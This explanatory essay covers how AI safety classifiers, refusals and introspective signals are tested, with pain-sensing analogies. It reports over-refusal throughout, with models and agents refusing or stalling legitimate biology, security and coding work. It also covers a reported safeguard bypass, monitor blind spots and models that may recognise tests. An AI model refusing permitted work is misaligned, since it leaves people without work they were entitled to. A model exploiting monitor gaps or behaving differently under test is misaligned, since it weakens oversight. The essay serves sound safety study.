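In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. A flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but outside testers whose questions concentrated on the sensitive subjects saw higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, and the testing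 company Vals AI reported refusals for nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Many of these false alarms were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This follows the smoke detector principle, except that the developer and the public get most of the protection while particular users put up with the false alarms.

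Harmful requests are hard to classify partly because some work is dual use, meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Companies hire people to break into their systems and find weak points, and whether a break-in is a crime depends on who does it and with whose permission. If an authorised tester and a criminal send identical requests, a classifier that reads only the request has to treat them alike. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

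Other evidence about the user can distinguish such cases. An authorised tester can show a contract, for example. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to versions of its models with fewer restrictions. This resembles the conclusion from Brand's glove that people should be able to override a warning, but only on separate evidence.

A later change to Fable 5's classifiers reduced misses but increased false alarms. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked that approach in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

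In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for biology to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Anthropic attributes this to the classifier better distinguishing harmless from dual-use questions, and reports that the classifier still generally flags dangerous ones. But the announcement does not include how often the classifier missed dangerous questions before and after the change. Raising the threshold would also have reduced false alarms, so the 85 percent figure does not show how much of the drop came from better discrimination.

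False alarms remain common in some fields. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, tells users to expect them often in routine cybersecurity work and does not recommend the models for professional biology. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

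### Alarming words in safe requests

The classifiers caused most of the trouble in these cases, because Fable 5 itself seldom refuses harmless requests in the areas Anthropic tested, such as user wellbeing and bias. Earlier models were known for such refusals, which researchers call over-refusal. Most safety tests measured only harmful answers when *XSTest* (2023) introduced an early test for over-refusal. It used a small set of handwritten safe prompts that a model should answer, along with unsafe ones for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the safe prompts contain words that often signal danger. For instance, a programmer who asks how to "kill a process" wants to stop a running program.

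A model can make this mistake if it learns a shortcut. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 20 percent of the harmful requests in its training data and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. The word has a likelihood ratio of 200, and a model that refuses whenever it appears will be right most of the time in training. Among questions about computers, the word may be equally common in harmful and harmless requests, which gives a ratio of 1. The model still refuses when it sees the word, even though the word no longer helps distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

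Training data in which harmless and harmful requests share words can make a model less likely to treat those words as signs of harm. This is one reason the constitution for Anthropic's classifiers lists permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones, and Sharma and colleagues call the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal. Paired prompts can show that a model depends on a word, but not where inside the model the mistake arises.

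Developers report that over-refusal is now rare on general tests. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In computer security tests, by contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

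Refusal rates are much higher in specialised tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave leading models biology prompts at several levels of risk. The models refused 30.2 percent outright and complied only partly with another 15.8 percent, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Three models refused more than half of the prompts in the lowest-risk tier, which the researchers had written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of these and 51.9 percent of the borderline prompts, the reverse of what a harm signal should produce. The test records only how the system responded, so some of these refusals may have come from a classifier in front of the model.

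*BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some of which encoded toxins. Sometimes a model refused to examine a sequence.

| Model | Declined to screen toxins | Declined to screen harmless sequences | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 11.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | None |

The first two models refused a similar share of toxins, but a refusal from Opus 4.8 is much better evidence that a sequence is a toxin. Haiku 4.5 screened every sequence and allowed all but one, a harmless sequence that it rejected for containing invalid codes. It therefore raised no false alarms about hazards, but it also missed every toxin. *BioFirewall* also warns against treating a refusal to screen as a finding of danger. Counting these refusals as detections changes the measured detection rate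 about tenfold.

Agents that carry out tasks show the same imbalance. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether agents would go ahead with an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1 percent of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1 percent of those where they should have held back. About half of the 106 cases were included specifically to provoke needless refusals, so the first figure overstates how often agents would stop needlessly in ordinary work.

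Rates like these can go out of date within weeks, as they did for Fable 5's biology classifier. *BioTIER* (2026) therefore retested four leading models in July, with the same prompts and grading as in May. The test has 542 biology prompts, some that models should refuse and others that they should answer.

### Recognising harm without refusing

When a model refuses a safe request, it may have represented the request as harmful, or the request may have triggered a refusal even though the model represented it as safe. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in versions of the openly available models Llama and Qwen.

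The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At each point, they compared the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused with those for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group the model's mistakes resembled.

| Mistake | Activations at the end of the request resemble | Activations at the end of the prompt resemble |
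|---|---|---|
| Answers a harmful request | Harmful requests | Requests the model answers |
| Refuses a harmless request | Harmless requests | Requests the model refuses |

In both kinds of mistake, the activations tended to reflect whether the request was actually harmful at first, and the model's wrong response only later. When the model answers a harmful request, the harm signal is present but doesn't lead to a refusal, much as a person with asymbolia feels pain but isn't moved to avoid it. When the model refuses a harmless request, there is no harm signal. If this explains refusals of prompts like "kill a process", teaching the model to recognise harm better would not prevent them, because the fault is in what triggers the refusal.

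Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations directly. Shifting the activations of a harmless request towards those of either harmful or refused requests made the models refuse it. The researchers then added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the activations towards those of harmful requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them towards those of refused requests generally left it at "No".

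*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* concludes that the second change triggers a refusal without altering the model's assessment of harm. A reader of the LessWrong post on the paper pointed out that a real refusal would mean declining to answer the question, not answering "No". The researchers replied that the change may make the model produce words typical of refusals. But "No" could be such a word, so the model's "No" is weak evidence that its assessment of harm stayed the same. The switch to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because a tendency to refuse would not produce it.

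Increasing the harm signal also leads to refusal, so the two signals are not independent. Plausibly, the harm signal normally helps cause refusal, but other features of the request can also cause or prevent it. Further training that made the models accept harmful requests left the harm signal almost unchanged, which fits this account.

If a model accepts a harmful request but its activations still mark the request as harmful, a developer can use those activations to detect it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by the harm signal alone. On one type of harmful request that Qwen2 tended to accept, the detector was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. The probe that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 also uses the main model's activations, but its success does not show that harm and refusal are separate in that model.

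Another approach is to strengthen the connection between the two signals. *HARC* (2026) found separate directions for harm and refusal in five families of models and trained the models to make refusal follow the harm signal more closely. This made them harder to misuse without increasing over-refusal. However, a stronger connection also means that errors in the harm signal affect refusal more, and it cannot supply information missing from the request, such as whether a security tester has permission.

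## Testing whether a warning signal still tracks its target

Making a model refuse whenever its harm signal rises is useful only if the signal rises for harmful requests and not for harmless ones. To test this signal, or a patient's sense of pain, testers need a ground truth, meaning the best available judgment of whether the target state is present, made independently of the signal. They can then check whether the signal fires when the state is present, whether it is off when the state is absent, and whether behaviour changes when it fires.

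### Does the signal fire when it should?

Doctors test for congenital insensitivity to pain with a stimulus that hurts without injuring. GeneReviews recommends pressing a pen onto the nail bed with a force of 5 to 10 kg, and advises against rubbing the breastbone, which bruises before it hurts much. It reports that examiners have wrongly judged children to be insensitive because the stimulus was too weak. In any such test, the lack of a signal counts as a failure only if the stimulus would have triggered a working one.

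Quantitative sensory testing is more precise. The standard version uses seven devices to take 13 measurements, such as the temperature at which heat becomes painful and the lightest touch a person can feel. *Test–retest reliability of a simple bedside-quantitative sensory testing battery* explains how this method compares each result with those of healthy people of the same age and sex. A score more than 1.96 standard deviations below their average counts as an abnormal loss of feeling, and one more than 1.96 above it counts as an abnormal gain. A single abnormal score is weak evidence of a sensory problem, because about 5 percent of healthy people fall outside this range on any one measurement, and about 40 percent would do so at least once in ten independent measurements.

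McDermott and colleagues tested three adults with SCN9A-related insensitivity to pain, who felt no pain even when the stimuli reached the devices' limits. The participants detected touch and vibration normally, which suggests that they understood the task and that their large nerve fibres worked. They were worse than most people at detecting warmth and cold, which depends on small fibres.

Sensory tests use artificial stimuli, whereas inspecting a limb that lacks pain sensation can reveal real injuries that the person did not feel. AI developers can similarly plant faults, such as wrong answers or harmful requests, and count how many the signal detects. They can also look for real faults in a sample of ordinary cases that it did not flag.

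### Planting a concept in a language model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026) planted states in Claude models to test whether they can report on their own activations. He began with 50 random words. For each word, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The remaining pattern represents the word's concept.

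Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added the pattern for a concept, such as bread, while the model answered. A trial succeeded only if the model gave a coherent answer that reported an injected thought and named the concept correctly. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

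Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the most effective strength, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A report is therefore good evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that there was none. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model catches 20 percent of those, a trial without a report still has a 44 percent chance of containing an injection.

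Weak injections often had no visible effect, while very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In some trials the concept affected the answer even though the model denied detecting it. After Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, the model replied that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

Later studies suggest that a model's activations often contain information about an injection that its answer does not reflect. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight openly available models and asked them whether their computation had changed. Their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). Yet in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alterations, probes on the activations detected them with 95.8 and 75 percent accuracy.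 One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after a real alteration (AUROC 0.647).

Changing the prompt can bring out some of this information. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect. The model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed a refusal-promoting direction from the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. The low original detection rates therefore seem to come partly from a high threshold for saying yes.

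The choice of injection also affects how well models detect it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three fairly small models to identify the position. The models were right in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, against 10 percent for guessing. But Zou and colleagues used the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Ferrara's models were of similar size, with at most 15 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain why they did so much worse.

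### How many tests are enough

Suppose a signal misses a share p of all faults. The probability that it catches 300 independent faults in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a warning signal misses nothing in 300 tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 percent, because a higher miss rate would produce a perfect score less than 5 percent of the time. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this bound.

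The tests must be independent. If a tester writes ten faults and rewords each one 30 times, a signal that catches one version of a fault will probably catch the others too. The 300 results may then provide little more evidence than ten tests, for which a perfect score gives an upper bound of 26 percent on the miss rate.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. Lindsey found none in 100 trials, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3 percent. A 3 percent rate would be acceptable in many experiments, but a monitor that checked a million ordinary answers a day would raise 30,000 false alarms at that rate.

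Developers often add a second monitor to catch faults the first one misses. If each misses 10 percent of faults and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But if they miss exactly the same faults, the second monitor catches nothing new and the pair still misses 10 percent.

Errors can be related even if neither monitor influences the other. Suppose one fault in ten is well disguised, and each monitor misses 82 percent of the disguised faults and 2 percent of the rest. Each then misses 10 percent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the share that both miss is

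0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.068,

or nearly seven times as much as the simple calculation predicts. Two monitors with different weaknesses could instead jointly miss less than 1 percent. Testers can find out by giving both monitors the same faults and counting how many get past both.

### Does the signal fall silent when nothing is wrong?

Quantitative sensory testing can also reveal false alarms, since one of its 13 measurements is whether a harmless light stroke on the skin hurts. Constant back pain is harder to test because the examiner can't remove a possible injury to see whether the pain stops, and has to rely on imperfect scans.

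AI researchers can run control trials in which they inject nothing. Without these trials, a model that always reported an injection would seem to have perfect detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma 3 27B, before post-training, reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials with one and 42 percent of trials without one. The likelihood ratio was about 1, so a report gave almost no evidence of an injection. In another model, reporting rates differed between the two kinds of trial only after a stage of post-training that uses comparisons between preferred and rejected responses.

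An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey checked for this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and injections did not make it say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions closer to the original one. At one setting, injections led a large Qwen model to say that it felt as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 percent. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

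Models are also much better at detecting an injection than at identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of trials at any layer, and about three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that processes images and text. The model detected 61 percent of injected concepts but named only 3.3 percent.

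| Study | Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the right concept | 0 of 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B before post-training | About 40% | 42% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B after post-training | 11% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same model with refusal reduced | 64% | 7% |
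| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B at its best layer | 54% of coherent answers | 0 of 30 trials |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 0% |

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these experiments can't show whether a model detects that its activations have been altered or only that something is unusual, because with only normal and injected trials, both are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its activations. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often classified these trials as injections. Even when given "the text was manipulated" as another possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

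Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect general anomaly detection. That might be good enough for flagging cases for a person to investigate, but if the reports were treated as evidence of tampering, odd prompts would cause false alarms. The results of Zou and colleagues partly address this objection, because a tendency to say yes or a vague sense that something is unusual would not be enough to identify the right position, though a detector of local anomalies could still identify it.

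False alarms can also depend on details that should not matter. In the position task, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly reported an injection in 3 percent of control trials when the position labels were letters in alphabetical order, and in 87 percent when they were shuffled digits.

### What nobody learns from blocked cases

Acting on a warning signal can prevent people from finding out whether it was right. A patient who has healed but still rests whenever it hurts never discovers that moving is safe. Similarly, if a harm classifier blocks every request it flags, nobody sees what the users would have done with the answers, so nobody learns which flags were wrong. Retraining the classifier only on requests it allowed would not help, because those requests include none that it wrongly blocked.

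One remedy is to have people review a random sample of flagged requests without releasing the answers. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged 4,095 of a million requests, of which 95 were harmful. A sample of 400 flagged requests would contain about nine harmful ones, enough to show that most flags were false. But reviewers who see only the request can't settle dual-use cases either.

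Random review is also an inefficient way to find misses. In the same example, the classifier missed only five harmful requests among the roughly 996,000 it did not flag, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 of those to find one miss. Planted harmful requests measure the miss rate with far less work, provided they resemble real ones.

A simulation can safely show what a blocked action would have done. For example, a developer could let an AI agent run a suspicious command on an isolated copy of a computer system and see whether the command deletes files or copies passwords. Simulation works less well for answers that people would use in the outside world, because it can't show what a particular person would do with instructions for growing a bacterium.

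With delayed release, the system holds a flagged request while someone gathers more evidence, such as a contract that authorises a security test. If the evidence is good enough, the user gets the answer and the developer can observe what happens next. But legitimate users have to wait, and the developer sees outcomes only for the requests that seemed safest.

Releasing a random share of flagged cases would give the least biased evidence. That might be reasonable for a filter that blocks rude language, where a mistake does little harm. For a classifier that guards against weapons, releasing 1 percent of the 4,095 flagged requests would mean answering 41 of them, about one of which would be harmful. If that answer helped someone make a nerve agent, learning that the other 40 users were innocent could not justify the deaths. The harm might also come years later or never be traced to the answer,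 so the release might not show whether the flag was correct. Doctors likewise X-ray a suspected fracture instead of having the patient walk on it to see whether the bone gives way.

### Does behaviour change when the signal fires?

An accurate warning can still fail to prevent harm, so testers also need to record how people respond to it. *Efficacy of at home monitoring of foot temperature for risk reduction* reports this for the largest of its five trials. Of the 151 people who measured their foot temperature, 83 found a hot spot, but only 24 of those 83 followed the trial's instruction to walk less. Ulcers developed at or next to a measured spot in 44 of the 151 people and in 57 of the 153 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

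In an earlier trial, people who found hot spots reduced their walking by an average of 1,725 steps a day. Ulcers developed in 5 of the 59 people who measured their feet and 17 of the 58 who did not. The contrast with the larger trial suggests that the thermometer helps more when people act on it, but the earlier trial was smaller and had a high risk of bias. If the larger trial had recorded only ulcers, readers could not tell whether its weaker result came from a poor signal or from people ignoring a good one.

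Language models can also learn to detect interference without learning to resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes seven models that researchers trained to report injected concepts. Detection reached 95.5 percent for concepts outside the training data, with no false alarms in control trials. Yet on a set of factual questions, the models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to the injections than before training.

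Researchers can directly test how much a signal affects a system's behavior by changing the signal and keeping the input the same. Zou and colleagues did this with attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between parts of a text. In a trial with an injection, they replaced the output of 32 heads with the output those heads had produced without one. The models then denied more often that anything had changed, even when other heads still carried information about the position. The reverse replacement also made the models report injections in trials that had none, so these heads help cause the report.

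Lindsey tested whether models use such information when they haven't been told about injected thoughts. He made it look as though the model had answered "bread" to an unrelated prompt, then asked whether it had meant to. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected "bread" into its activations before the answer, it tended to accept the word as intentional. Its explanation therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text, but the injected activations led it to claim a word it had not chosen.

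### Repeating the test as the signal changes

A signal that works today may fail later, as when diabetes gradually numbs a foot. *Practical guidelines on the prevention and management of diabetes-related foot disease* (Schaper, van Netten and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing sensation every year in people whose feet still seem healthy. The examiner checks whether the person can feel a nylon filament pressed against the foot with a force of 10 grams, or the vibration of a tuning fork.

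Once protective sensation is lost, the guidelines rely more on inspecting the foot itself. They recommend professional checks every 6 to 12 months for people at low risk and every 1 to 3 months for those at high risk, such as people who have already had an ulcer. They also recommend that patients examine their own feet every day. Schaper and colleagues note that the intervals for professional checks are based on expert opinion, because no published evidence supports them. For people born unable to feel pain, GeneReviews recommends that an orthopaedic specialist X-ray the lower spine, hips, knees and ankles every one to three years.

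A warning signal in an AI system can drift because developers update the model or the monitor, or because users start sending different requests. Developers can't tell which has happened from the number of flags. If that number doubles, harmful requests may have become more common, or the monitor may have started to flag more harmless ones. Developers can separate these explanations by running the same planted faults and harmless controls through the system after each update. If the test results stay the same but the number of flags changes, the traffic has probably changed.

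The set of planted faults must be large enough to reveal a change in the miss rate. If the rate rises from 5 to 10 percent, the expected number of misses in 300 faults rises from 15 to 30, which chance would seldom produce. With 60 faults it rises from 3 to 6, which could easily be luck. Developers also need new faults, because the old ones can't show whether the monitor recognises a kind of attack that appeared after they wrote the test.

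### When the test itself misleads

Planted faults may not resemble real ones. Lindsey warns that concept injection puts a model in a situation unlike any in its training or ordinary use. Results from one kind of planted fault may also not carry over to another. The model that detected 61 percent of injected concepts in *Did I See It or Think It?* detected only 9 percent of injections in random directions. In *Steering Awareness*, how reliably trained models detected new kinds of injection depended closely on how similar those injections were to the ones used in training.

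A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In most of the introspection experiments, the prompt announced the test, which seems to have helped models detect the injected concepts. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to detect the concept in just 2 of 50 injection trials. Injections can reveal a test even if the prompt doesn't mention them, so *Steering Awareness* concludes that researchers can't assume a model won't notice them. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Training a model on a monitor's output can also make that output weaker evidence, in keeping with Goodhart's law.

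Finally, the ground truth may be a proxy too. In sensory testing, the examiner controls the temperature of the probe but has to rely on the patient to say whether it hurts. In most of the introspection studies, the researchers knew whether they had injected a concept, but another language model judged whether each answer reported one. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of denials as reports, a model that never raises a false alarm will seem to raise one in every 100 control trials, and running more trials will not correct the error. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting only a position label or "none" as an answer.
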